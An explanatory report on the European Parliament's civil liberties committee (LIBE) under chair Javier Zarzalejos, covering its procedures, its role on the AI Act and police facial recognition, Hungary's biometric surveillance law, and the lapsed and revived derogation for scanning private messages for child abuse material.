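# The European Parliament's civil liberties committee under Javier Zarzalejos, from 2024

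## Who leads the committee and what they can decide

The European Parliament's Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE) is responsible for most EU law on asylum and migration, borders, police and judicial cooperation, privacy and fundamental rights. It also handles parts of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. LIBE had 75 members when the parliamentary term began in July 2024. It is now one of 22 standing committees, according to the European Parliament's *Meet the chairs of Parliament's committees*.

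LIBE prepares Parliament's position on proposed laws but cannot pass them itself. The full Parliament, called the plenary, can accept, change or reject the committee's work. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes legislation, which normally becomes law only if Parliament and the Council, in which national governments negotiate, adopt the same text. LIBE also questions officials and holds hearings. EUobserver's *LIBE* (2024), a profile of the committee, attributes much of its standing to its ability to cross-examine senior officials and open inquiries.

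### The bureau

A committee's bureau consists of its chair and up to four vice-chairs. LIBE elected the following five members on 23 July 2024, for two and a half years.

| Office | Member | Political group | Country | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Javier Zarzalejos | European People's Party (EPP) | Spain | By acclamation |
| First vice-chair | Marina Kaljurand | Socialists and Democrats | Estonia | 49, against 25 for Marieke Ehlers |
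| Second vice-chair | Charlie Weimers | European Conservatives and Reformists | Sweden | 37 for, 34 against, 2 abstentions |
| Third vice-chair | Alessandro Zan | Socialists and Democrats | Italy | 51 for, 17 against, 6 abstentions |
| Fourth vice-chair | Estrella Galán | The Left | Spain | 46 for, 24 against, 2 abstentions |

The names match the European Parliament's list of that day's results, and the vote counts come from a press release republished by IEU Monitoring (2024). Ehlers, the Dutch candidate who lost to Kaljurand, belongs to Patriots for Europe, a new far-right group. The other groups kept the Patriots and the smaller Europe of Sovereign Nations out of all 20 of Parliament's committee chairs, Europa Press reported, while the European Conservatives and Reformists, who also sit to the right of the EPP, received three. The Conservatives kept their place in the LIBE bureau by only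 three votes.

Rule 219 of the Parliament's Rules of Procedure (formerly Rule 213; European Parliament, 2021) requires the committee to elect a bureau again two and a half years after the first election, so the next vote falls in early 2027. At the same point in the previous term, LIBE re-elected its chair and every vice-chair (Agence Europe, *Eight parliamentary committees and three sub-committees renew their bureaux*, 2022). The European Parliament's official page *Javier Zarzalejos* still listed him as chair in spring 2026. It is less clear whether all four vice-chairs have kept their posts.

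Reporting on the mid-term elections has so far focused on Parliament's top posts. In October 2026, Euronews reported in *Parliament's centrist leaders set to stay as political tensions deepen* (2026) that those leaders were on course for re-election despite divisions in the centrist alliance. By 7 December, tensions between the EPP, the Socialists and the liberals were complicating Roberta Metsola's bid for a third term as Parliament's President, according to Euronews' *Metsola’s third-term bid faces centrist tensions* (2026). The groups normally share out committee chairs in the same round, so a dispute over the presidency could also affect who chairs LIBE.

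### Javier Zarzalejos

Zarzalejos came to Parliament from FAES, a liberal-conservative Spanish think tank that he led. He has sat on LIBE since 2019. In his first term he was a shadow rapporteur for the regulation on removing terrorist content online. A shadow rapporteur follows a proposal for their political group and negotiates with the rapporteur, a member from another group who writes Parliament's position and leads the negotiations on it. Zarzalejos became rapporteur for the CSA Regulation, the permanent law on preventing and detecting child sexual abuse online that the Commission proposed in May 2022.

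Zarzalejos succeeded another Spaniard, the Socialist Juan Fernando López Aguilar, as chair. Agence Europe's *Spain’s Javier Zarzalejos succeeds his compatriot Juan Fernando López Aguilar* described the vote as expected. Europa Press noted that Zarzalejos is the first member of Spain's conservative People's Party to chair LIBE since the committee acquired legislative powers.

A chair can still handle individual files. In February 2026 Zarzalejos was rapporteur for LIBE's report on the appointment of the European Chief Prosecutor. In March he was a shadow rapporteur on extending the interim derogation, the temporary exception to EU privacy rules that lets services scan private messages for child sexual abuse.

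In remarks on his election, which IEU Monitoring republished, Zarzalejos named three top priorities: immigration, now that the EU had agreed new asylum rules; stronger joint action against organised and newer kinds of crime; and the defence of the rule of law. "Europeans citizens have the right to demand security," he added. He did not list artificial intelligence, but EUobserver's profile of him three months later mentioned it, along with encrypted communication, as a tool for criminals. In that profile, he called for solutions that balance the needs of law enforcement against fundamental rights and privacy.

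Migration remains on the agenda. The EU Migration Pact entered its implementation phase on 12 June 2026, and several members gave a press briefing to mark the occasion (European Parliament, *Briefing on the entry into application of the EU Migration Pact*, 2026).

### From proposal to plenary vote

Parliament's President decides which committee receives a proposal. Under Rule 48, committees and political groups have two weeks to challenge the choice, and the Conference of Presidents, made up of the President and the group leaders, settles any dispute. *The European Parliament's new Rules of Procedure* (Mańko, 2024) explains the reform that rewrote this procedure from 16 July 2024. Two or three committees with equal claims can work jointly. Each appoints a rapporteur, the chairs take turns presiding, and majorities are counted as if all the members belonged to one committee. LIBE dealt with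 the AI Act under an earlier version of this joint procedure.

Once LIBE has a proposal, the political groups bargain over who will write the report as rapporteur. Each group may name a coordinator, who speaks for it in the committee. Under Rule 220, formerly Rule 214 (European Parliament, 2019), the chair convenes the coordinators to prepare decisions, especially on procedure and the choice of rapporteur. By custom, each group has points in proportion to its size and uses them to claim the reports it wants. Formally, under Rule 51, the whole committee appoints the rapporteur from among its members or permanent substitutes. The chair has no separate right to choose the rapporteur, but Rule 51 does not prevent the committee from appointing the chair.

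The far right is excluded from committee chairs but still has coordinators, because every group names its own. EUobserver's list from October 2024 includes Lena Düpont for the EPP, Birgit Sippel for the Socialists, Fabienne Keller for the liberal group Renew Europe, Fabrice Leggeri for the Patriots and Milan Uhrik for the Sovereign Nations. Leggeri used to run Frontex, the EU border agency, and LIBE questioned him relentlessly when he held that job. Galán was coordinator for The Left as well as vice-chair.

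The chair's own powers largely concern the committee's timetable. Under Rule 222 of the January 2025 Rules of Procedure (European Parliament, 2025), LIBE meets when the chair convenes it or Parliament's President requests a meeting, and the chair submits the draft agenda. Under Rule 52, the chair can also propose setting a deadline for amendments without waiting for a draft report, but a tenth of the committee's members, eight out of 75, can block the proposal.

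Normally, the rapporteur writes a draft report and members table amendments. The rapporteur and the shadow rapporteurs then look for compromise wording that can win a majority. Other committees may give opinions if the subject falls substantially within their field. LIBE must vote on the amendments in those opinions, and since 2024 a committee whose amendment fails in LIBE can put it directly to the plenary.

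The committee can adopt the report by a majority of the votes cast, but it needs a majority of its members to open negotiations on it, which is 38 votes in a committee of 75, however many members are absent. Rule 71, now Rule 72, set out this requirement (European Parliament, 2023). Parliament announces the committee's decision at the start of the next plenary session. A tenth of all Members then have until the end of the following day to demand a plenary vote, and the European Parliament's *Amendments to Parliament’s Rules of Procedure implementing the parliamentary reform ‘Parliament 2024’* (2024) extended that right to committees that have given an opinion. If nobody demands a vote, negotiations begin from a text the plenary has never voted on. If the plenary rejects the mandate, the report goes on the agenda of the following session, where it is open to amendment.

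Parliament, Council and Commission negotiate the final text in meetings called trilogues. Under Rule 75 the rapporteur leads Parliament's team, but the committee chair, or a vice-chair the chair designates, presides over it. Every group that wishes to take part sends its shadow rapporteur. Presiding is the most important task a vice-chair can receive on a proposal. Since 2024 a vice-chair who is a shadow rapporteur on the same file may not preside. If neither the chair nor a vice-chair can attend, the chair must inform Parliament's President beforehand, and the rapporteur presides at that trilogue only.

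Zarzalejos is both chair and rapporteur on the CSA Regulation, and Rule 75 does not expressly address this combination. On a literal reading, he may preside over the negotiating team while serving as rapporteur, since the rule bars only shadow rapporteurs from presiding. Yet the 2024 amendment treats a presiding rapporteur as an exception that needs advance notice, which suggests that its drafters wanted different people in the two roles. A chair in this position can satisfy both readings by designating a vice-chair to preside, although the rapporteur is then choosing who presides. Under the 2023 text, the person presiding over the team and the rapporteur report back to the committee together after each trilogue, so LIBE hears one account instead of two if the same member holds both posts.

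A provisional agreement returns to LIBE, which votes once on the whole text and decides by a majority of the votes cast. If LIBE approves it, the plenary normally also takes a single vote, but it can decide to vote on amendments if a political group or a twentieth of Members request this. If the agreement fails in the plenary's single vote, it is reopened to amendment at a later sitting.

The required majority changes at second reading, when Parliament must respond to the Council's own position. Parliament can reject or amend that position only with a majority of all its Members, 361 out of 720, so absences and abstentions help the Council's text.

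The plenary can also shorten or skip the committee stage. Under Rule 170, it can use an urgent procedure for proposals that result from unforeseen developments. In exceptional cases, it can then vote with only an oral report from the committee or no report at all, and the usual steps for approving a negotiating mandate do not apply. Parliament used the urgent procedure to bypass LIBE on the interim derogation.

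### Oversight and its limits

Hearings are LIBE's most visible tool. In March 2026 it held a joint hearing with two other committees on democracy and elections "in the AI era" and questioned Magnus Brunner, the Commissioner for Internal Affairs and Migration, on the coming revision of the mandate of Europol, the EU police agency. The European Parliament's Swedish-language page for the committee, *Utskottet för medborgerliga fri- och rättigheter samt rättsliga och inrikes frågor*, lists both events.

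LIBE cannot force anyone to attend. If an official or a company refuses, the committee can ask Parliament's President to act under Rule 127, but the available measures are modest: withdrawing long-term access badges, issuing a formal statement of dissatisfaction, or asking the organisation to explain its refusal to the group leaders. Commissioners have a firmer obligation, because a revised agreement between Parliament and the Commission requires the responsible Commissioner to attend committee debates, according to European Interest's *New agreement with the Commission to strengthen Parliament’s role in EU legislation*.

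LIBE can propose a "special scrutiny hearing" of one or more Commissioners on matters of major political importance, but the Conference of Presidents decides whether to hold it, and Parliament's President or a vice-president chairs it. A formal committee of inquiry can request documents and invite witnesses to testify under oath, but a witness may decline the oath.

Parliamentary questions take less effort and are more routine. The Rules (European Parliament, 2025) provide for oral questions with a plenary debate (Rule 142), written questions (Rule 144) and question time in committee (Rule 226). An answer puts the Commission's position on record but does not oblige the Commission to change it. The Conference of Presidents decides which oral questions reach the plenary agenda.

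Some laws empower the Commission to supplement or amend their less essential parts through delegated acts. Under Rule 114, LIBE can propose that Parliament object to a delegated act in its field. The objection legally blocks the act if the plenary adopts it within the deadline set in the underlying law, again by a majority of all Members. Parliament cannot rewrite the act itself.

LIBE and national parliaments jointly scrutinise Europol and Eurojust, the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors. For Europol, members of LIBE and of the national parliaments sit in a Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group, which questions the agency's leadership. The group can request documents and publish conclusions, but it cannot give Europol instructions. Eurojust answers to an interparliamentary committee meeting, where members can examine the agency's general activities. The regulation that governs Eurojust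 excludes specific operational cases from the discussion. Eurojust's *Mr Javier Zarzalejos, Member of European Parliament* (2024) records that the agency's president, Michael Schmid, met Zarzalejos ahead of one such meeting in December 2024.

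## The AI Act and police use of biometric identification

The AI Act regulates artificial intelligence according to the harm a system could do. It bans a few uses, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems and leaves most other AI lightly regulated. Much of the Act is product law, which is the field of Parliament's Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO). But its limits on police biometrics have their legal basis in the EU treaties' article on personal data, which is LIBE's field, so the two committees negotiated the Act together. The rapporteurs were Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, for IMCO and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal who has since left Parliament, for LIBE.

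Facial recognition was among the hardest parts of the AI Act to negotiate. In June 2023 Parliament voted to ban police from using it to identify people in public in real time, with no exceptions. National governments wanted exceptions for serious crime and terrorism, and the Act that entered into force in August 2024 contains several.

### The joint group on implementation

In 2024 the coordinators of IMCO and LIBE set up a working group to monitor how the Commission and national governments apply the Act, according to Regulamento IA's *The implementation and enforcement of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, a copy of the committee's page. CADE's *European Parliament forms joint working group to monitor AI Act implementation* reported that the two committees were concerned about how transparently the Commission was staffing its new AI Office and about the role of civil society.

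Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Renew Europe, co-chairs the group for LIBE, and Benifei co-chairs it for IMCO. Kroet (2024), in *MEPs Michael McNamara and Brando Benifei picked as European Parliament's AI overseers*, confirmed both names with a Parliament spokesperson. Members of the legal affairs, industry and culture committees also take part.

The group first met on 24 October 2024 and now meets monthly, mostly to question the people who apply the Act. On 4 February 2026, for example, it heard from the drafters of a code of practice on labelling AI-generated content and from Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, on the Commission's plan to amend the Act. The co-chairs report back to their committees, and the group's European Parliament page links to recordings of these reports. In a January 2025 report, Benifei criticised the early stages of implementation. Agence Europe reported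 the complaint under the headline *European Parliament’s monitoring groups note lack of transparency and resources*.

The best-known letter to the Commission came from individual members rather than the group. In March 2025, Benifei (2025) and other negotiators of the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, about a draft code of practice for general-purpose AI models. They objected that the draft made it "suddenly entirely voluntary" for companies to assess and reduce some risks to fundamental rights and democracy, according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They asked her to reject the code if it did not reflect the Act's principles. When the final version appeared in July, Benifei and McNamara called it a compromise that gave a first layer of protection, but worried about how it would work in practice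 (Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*).

Neither the group nor LIBE can enforce the Act. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and national market surveillance authorities supervise most other systems. For systems the police use, that authority must be the national data protection regulator or a body that meets the same conditions. Each country decides how far regulators can fine its public authorities. If a government breaks the Act, the Commission can take it to the EU's Court of Justice.

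National enforcement started late. Benifei told national parliamentarians in April 2026 that only eight member states had named their central contact authority by March, although they had been required to do so since August 2025. Keuten (2026) records his remarks in *Le règlement sur l’intelligence artificielle*, a report to the Belgian parliament.

The European Data Protection Supervisor enforces the Act for EU bodies, including Europol and Frontex. In *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, a speech to the group, Supervisor Wiewiórowski (2026) said that the high-risk AI his office had found in EU bodies was concentrated in employment and in security and justice. He had also asked EU institutions to check whether they were using any AI that the Act prohibits, and none reported any. Both findings depend on what the institutions disclosed about themselves.

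### The Digital Omnibus on AI

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act to delay its main duties, which cover high-risk systems. These were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that would help companies comply were not ready. The Commission wanted the start date to depend on when standards and guidance became available, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028.

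IMCO chose Arba Kokalari, a Swedish EPP member, as its rapporteur, and LIBE chose McNamara (Agence Europe (2026), in *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act*). Their February draft replaced the Commission's flexible timetable with fixed dates, restored duties on companies to teach their staff about AI, and narrowed the use of sensitive personal data (Bertuzzi (2026), in *Leading EU lawmakers push for fixed AI Act deadlines*).

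| Date in 2026 | Vote | For | Against | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 March | IMCO and LIBE, negotiating position | 101 | 9 | 8 |
| 26 March | Plenary, negotiating position | 569 | 45 | 23 |
| 2 June | IMCO and LIBE, agreement with the Council | 93 | 4 | 15 |
| 16 June | Plenary, agreement with the Council | 423 | 57 | 174 |

The committee figures come from the European Outdoor Group (2026), a trade body, and Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). The plenary figures come from the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* and Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Support in the plenary fell by 146 votes between March and June, but few members moved to outright opposition. Votes against rose by 12 and abstentions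 by 151.

Parliament secured the fixed dates it wanted in the deal of 7 May. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include most police AI, now start on 2 December 2027. Duties for AI built into regulated products as a safety component start on 2 August 2028. The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026.

Parliament accepted changes to other parts of its March position. It had wanted companies to watermark AI-generated content by 2 November 2026, but the final law gives existing systems until 2 December. It had also supported lighter duties for products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, radio equipment and toys (European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*). Two days before the deal, the European consumer organisation BEUC and others urged the negotiators to keep the Act's rules the same across all sectors (BEUC's *Open Joint Letter on the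 Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)). The negotiators removed the overlapping requirements only for machinery, a change that McNamara called limited.

The most visible addition is the ban on "nudification" apps, with which companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without consent. According to *AI Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the final vote, companies may not sell such systems in the EU without adequate safeguards against this use, and the ban also applies to those who use a system to make such material. The ban followed a scandal over sexualised images from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. McNamara said he was proud that Parliament had fought for it.

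Supporters of the delay argued that companies could not prepare properly without standards. McNamara presented the delay as a way to give companies legal certainty while preserving the structure of the Act. Kokalari, who told the plenary "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act," put more weight on cutting red tape.

Rights groups had opposed a delay before the Commission proposed one. 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) argued that industry was mainly responsible for holding up the standards and should not gain from it. The Commission also proposed that companies should no longer have to register systems in a public EU database if they judge them not to be high-risk. Parliament and the Council rejected this, but EDRi's *Safeguard the AI Act* (2026), an open letter from a network of digital rights groups, criticised their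 positions for still omitting from the database the reason a company gives for its exemption and the countries where it sells the system.

The standards argument is much weaker for the police than for manufacturers. A rule that an officer must ask a judge before searching for someone's face does not need a technical standard, but the Omnibus postponed that rule too.

### What the police may and may not do

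Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance, typically by matching their faces against a database. It excludes checks where a person confirms their own identity, such as at a passport gate. The Act treats live identification much more strictly than searches of recorded material.

Since 2 February 2025 the Act has banned the police from using real-time identification in publicly accessible places. "Real-time" includes short delays, so police cannot escape the ban by waiting a few minutes before running a search. There are exceptions when the use is strictly necessary to:

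- search for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- find or identify a suspect in one of the serious crimes listed in an annex to the Act, if the maximum sentence is at least four years in prison.

Police can rely on these exceptions only if their country has passed a law that allows some or all of them, and the country may set stricter limits. Euronews' *KI-Gesetz der EU* (2026) reported that facial recognition was already the subject of a political dispute in Italy in July 2026.

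Where national law allows real-time biometric identification, police must assess its effect on fundamental rights and register the system. A judge or an independent administrative authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, and a match alone cannot justify a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone. They must also notify the market surveillance and data protection authorities of each use.

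The Act classes searches of recorded footage as high-risk but does not prohibit them. Police looking for a particular suspect or convicted person need approval from a judge or an administrative authority, beforehand or within 48 hours. They do not need approval to first identify a possible suspect based on objective facts directly linked to the offence. This is a large exception, because identifying an unknown face in security footage is one of the most obvious uses of the technology. The Act still forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a criminal threat or a missing person.

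None of these rules apply to systems used exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes, whoever operates them. A police force cannot exempt an ordinary criminal investigation by calling it national security. But governments largely define national security for themselves, and it is hard for outsiders to check whether a particular use qualifies for the exemption.

The Omnibus left the real-time ban in place but postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027, including the approval rule for recorded footage and the ban on untargeted searches. It also postponed duties to assess risks, keep logs and ensure human oversight, which apply to other police AI as well, such as tools that assess the reliability of evidence or the risk that someone will reoffend. EU data protection law still applies, and Wiewiórowski stressed that data protection authorities keep their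 full powers over AI that processes personal data. In October 2026 the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency called for more controls on remote biometric identification (Interempresas' *La Agencia Europea de los Derechos Fundamentales reclama más controles*).

### Hungary's facial recognition law

On 18 March 2025, six weeks after the real-time ban took effect, Viktor Orbán's majority in the Hungarian National Assembly passed a law that tested it. *Act III of 2025* (2025) in effect banned Pride marches by prohibiting assemblies that conflicted with a 2021 "child protection" law, which restricted the portrayal of homosexuality and gender change to minors. Anyone who attended a banned assembly after police at the scene had told them of the ban committed an infraction, a petty offence punishable by a fine.

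The same Act allowed the authorities to use facial image analysis to identify unknown suspects in any infraction. Previously they could do so only for infractions punishable by confinement. The change applied well beyond Pride, to even the most minor offences in Hungarian law.

Critics argued that the system counted as real-time. Liberties, a European civil liberties network, pointed out that it could process newly recorded images and had a direct connection to the Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences, which makes the comparisons. EDRi's *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the prohibition* reached the same conclusion in a legal analysis. If they are right, the system's use clearly breaches the Act, because attending a march is far less serious than the crimes covered by the Act's exceptions. A further analysis, *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter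 of Fundamental Rights*, argued that the law also restricted freedom of assembly and expression.

Hungary's minister for EU affairs, János Bóka, said, "There is no such thing in Hungary as a Pride ban" (Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*). The Commission was critical but noncommittal. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it would not hesitate to act to uphold EU law (heise online's *Pride parades*). A spokesperson later said the Hungarian law's legality under the AI Act would depend on whether police used facial recognition live or retrospectively.

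Outsiders could not easily answer that question. According to an open letter published by the digital rights group epicenter.works (2025), campaigners' freedom of information requests had produced nothing useful about the technology. The letter called on the Commission to demand the technical details from Hungary and open infringement proceedings. If police photographed a crowd and ran the pictures days later, the search would probably count as retrospective. The Act's rules for such searches would arguably still forbid it, since they require a link to a criminal offence and Hungarian law does not class infractions as crimes. But those rules were not yet in force in 2025, and because of the Omnibus they still are not.

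More than 100,000 people attended Budapest Pride in June 2025 despite the ban. Observers saw facial recognition vans there and at Pride in Pécs, and the authorities opened criminal proceedings against the organisers, according to *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* by ECNL, a non-profit law centre. In September, ECNL and two partner organisations repeated the call for infringement proceedings (ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025)). A year after the law passed, ECNL said the use of facial recognition in Hungary was still unchallenged.

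Parliament debated both the assembly ban and the extension of facial recognition in plenary on 2 April 2025 (European Parliament, 2025). LIBE does not appear to have taken separate action on the facial recognition rules. Its main work on Hungary has been the much broader rule-of-law procedure under Article 7 of the EU Treaty.

A court ruling and an election changed the situation in Hungary more than the AI Act did. In April 2026 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the 2021 law breached EU law on several grounds (Modern Ghana's *LGBTQ rights in Hungary*). The same month, Péter Magyar defeated Orbán in a landslide. The Los Angeles Blade (2026) reported that Budapest Pride went ahead without restrictions on 27 June, although the 2025 provisions remained in force. The Hungarian civil liberties union TASZ (2026) argued in July that the court ruling had already stripped the assembly ban of its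 substance, but that parliament should still repeal it.

On 13 October 2026 the Hungarian parliament voted by 139 to 51 to remove the anti-LGBT provisions from the 2021 law (Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026)). The assembly ban relied on those provisions, so the vote removes most of the reason for it. The power to use facial recognition for any infraction did not rely on them, and reports of the vote do not mention its repeal. In June the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2026) had asked parliament to cut that power back to its earlier scope and then hold a public consultation on where facial recognition is necessary and proportionate.

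### Zarzalejos's record on AI

Zarzalejos has said little in public about AI and policing beyond his warning in 2024 that criminals use AI. His fullest recorded statement on the AI Act is a short speech to national parliamentarians on 15 April 2026. He called the joint group's work essential and said that cooperation between parliaments could help democratic scrutiny keep pace with technology and ensure countries apply the Act uniformly. Keuten's account of the speech contains nothing on facial recognition or the police.

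HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* covers a plenary vote on the Omnibus, but the package is so broad that Zarzalejos's vote would reveal little about his view of police biometrics. The view of his group, the EPP, is clearer. In June 2023 it tried to add exceptions to Parliament's proposed ban on real-time identification, but the plenary rejected them.

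McNamara deserves most of the credit for LIBE's work on the AI Act since 2024. He co-chairs the joint group and negotiated the Omnibus for the committee.

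## The temporary permission to scan private messages

Some email and messaging companies had scanned private messages for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) for years before the practice came into conflict with EU privacy law. The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 protects the confidentiality of messages and of traffic data, such as who contacted whom and when. At first it did not cover webmail, messaging apps or internet calls. A change in the legal definition of a communications service extended the directive to these services on 21 December 2020, and it has no exception for companies that scan for CSAM.

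In 2021 the EU adopted Regulation 2021/1232, the interim derogation, which suspended the ePrivacy Directive's confidentiality rules for companies that chose to scan private messages. Opponents call it "Chat Control 1.0". Companies still needed a legal ground for scanning under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. Lawmakers intended the derogation to last only until they had agreed a permanent law, and in 2024 they extended it to 3 April 2026.

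The version now in force keeps the original safeguards, according to the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026). Companies must use the least intrusive technology available, tell users that they scan, and delete data on suspected abuse within 12 months. They may not scan audio. A person must confirm any suspected new image or grooming before the company reports it, but a match with a known image can go to the police without that check.

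### Three kinds of detection

The oldest method looks for copies of known images. Software turns each picture into a digital fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of pictures that specialists have already verified as abuse. A cryptographic hash finds only exact copies, while a perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, also finds copies that someone has cropped, resized or filtered. Nobody can rebuild a picture from its hash, and the comparison reveals nothing about pictures that do not match, so the method misses all new abuse images.

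Companies use AI classifiers to find unknown images. Developers train these classifiers on labelled examples to estimate how likely a new picture is to show abuse. The company chooses the threshold score at which the software flags a picture. A low threshold catches more abuse but also flags more innocent pictures, such as a parent's photo of a child in the bath.

Classifiers for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child for sexual purposes, score text conversations on several characteristics and pass suspicious ones to moderators. The law requires them to rely on indicators such as an age difference and the likely involvement of a child. It also requires that they be unable to "deduce the substance" of a message, although it is hard to see how software could recognise grooming without analysing what people write.

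### Reports and errors

Most reports from companies go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit that forwards them to national police. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), its latest evaluation of the derogation, gives these figures for the EU.

| NCMEC reports concerning the EU | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
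|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 1,503,431 | 1,343,857 | 950,817 |
| From chat, messaging or email services | 1,015,200 | 831,700 | 344,200 |
| Grooming reports | 7,691 | 32,303 | 106,069 |

In 2024, reports from messaging services fell by more than total reports did. NCMEC attributes the fall partly to services adopting end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message.

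Five companies sent the Commission data on their scanning. Microsoft could not calculate an error rate. The other four did not give a separate rate for each technique, and they did not all count errors the same way.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% | 0.54% | A hash match that human reviewers did not confirm |
| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | A decision reversed after a user appealed |
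| Yubo | 20% | 13% | A flagged case on which moderators took no action |
| LinkedIn | 0% | 0% | An account restriction reversed on appeal |
| Microsoft | No rate | No rate | Not enough data |

Meta's reported error rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out mistakes that users never appealed. Google's is based on only ten errors among 1,834 flagged items in 2024. Yubo, a French social app, is the only one whose rate covers new images and grooming, and its rate was far higher.

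These rates describe only flagged messages. Estimating how many innocent messages a scan flags requires the false positive rate, the share of all innocent messages that the software wrongly flags. Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 as CSAM. The table applies three accuracy figures from the Commission's evaluation to those 9.6 billion items.

| Assumption | Innocent items flagged in a year |
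|---|---|
| PhotoDNA is wrong once in 50 billion items | About 0.2 |
| A classifier has 99% precision and correctly flags 26,000 items | About 260 |
| A classifier has a 0.1% false positive rate | About 9.6 million |

The last two figures describe the same product. Thorn, an American non-profit that makes detection software, says its classifier can reach 99% precision, which the Commission wrongly equated with a 0.1% false positive rate. Precision is the share of flagged items that are abuse, and it depends on how rare abuse is in the messages. With 9.6 million false alarms and 26,000 correct flags, precision would be about 0.3%.

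The number of innocent European messages flagged each year is therefore unknown. A proper estimate would need each technique's false positive rate on ordinary messages and the number of EU messages scanned with it. Only LinkedIn gave an EU volume. It scanned about 24 million images and videos in 2024 and identified one as CSAM. If the 3,742 grooming cases Yubo counted in 2024 were the ones its moderators confirmed, the moderators also looked at roughly 560 conversations that were not grooming.

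The benefits are nearly as hard to measure. Member states counted 22,473 identified child victims in 2024, but 19,344 of them were in Germany, whose figures include cases unrelated to the internet. Austria, which counted only children identified through NCMEC reports, found 13 in 2023. Sweden attributed 95 convictions to such reports that year. The Commission concluded that the data were "insufficient" to settle whether the derogation was proportionate, but that nothing indicated it was not. Patrick Breyer, a former member of Parliament for the German Pirate Party, objected in *Chat control evaluation report* that lawmakers should not keep an exception to fundamental rights on that basis. He has a point about the burden of proof, but the Austrian and Swedish figures show that some reports help identify victims and convict offenders.

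### Parliament lets the derogation lapse

On 19 December 2025 the Commission proposed extending the derogation by two years, to 3 April 2028. Birgit Sippel, the Socialists' coordinator, led Parliament's negotiations as LIBE's rapporteur, and Zarzalejos was the EPP's shadow rapporteur.

On 11 March 2026 the plenary voted by 458 to 103, with 63 abstentions, for a shorter and narrower extension, to 3 August 2027. Companies could have continued to search for known images, but could have looked for new images or grooming only in specific cases, for example after a report from a user or a trusted organisation. Parliament also wanted to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages and stop the scanning of traffic data. Sippel argued that a narrower law would "withstand judicial scrutiny", according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online*.

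National governments would discuss the end date but not the scope. Talks collapsed on 16 March after two trilogues. A spokesperson for Cyprus, which was chairing the Council, said most governments thought Parliament's limits would make the measure "ineffective" (Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026)).

The EPP tried to reopen negotiations, but on 26 March the plenary rejected the Commission's proposal by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Despite a last-ditch attempt by EPP group, European Parliament rejects extension*. The proposal received half as many votes in favour as the narrower version had 15 days earlier. The derogation lapsed after 3 April, and companies lost their legal protection for scanning private messages in the EU.

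Catherine De Bolle, the head of Europol, expressed grave concern on the day of the vote. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reported her warning about the effect on police work. Her concern was reasonable because most member states receive most or all of their reports from NCMEC, which relies on companies to find the material. Victims also benefit when companies remove old images, which can circulate for years after the abuse ends.

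### The Council and the EPP bring it back

A proposal rejected at first reading can still proceed if the Council wants it. In its address to the European Council, the meeting of national leaders, on 18 June, Parliament called for progress on the derogation "without further delay" and for an attempt to reach agreement at second reading, according to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the European Parliament* (2026). National ambassadors took up the idea on 26 June. The Council adopted its position on 2 July by written procedure, without ministers meeting to vote. Its text restored the old rules without any of the limits Parliament had voted for in March.

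Parliament's President normally delivers that address. EDRi's *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026) accuses Roberta Metsola, an EPP member, of suggesting that governments ignore the position of the institution she represents. In the address, she argued that the matter was urgent because the derogation had lapsed and the permanent law was not ready. Parliament had also backed some form of extension by a large majority on 11 March, which helps her case. But the plenary had since rejected the proposal, and she was inviting governments to try again without first getting a new mandate from it.

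The EPP then asked for the urgent procedure, which bypassed LIBE, the committee chaired by EPP member Zarzalejos. Parliament agreed in the week of 6 July by 331 votes to 304, with 11 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive* shows that EPP members voted 172 to 1 in favour, but the request would have failed without the 80 Socialists who also supported it.

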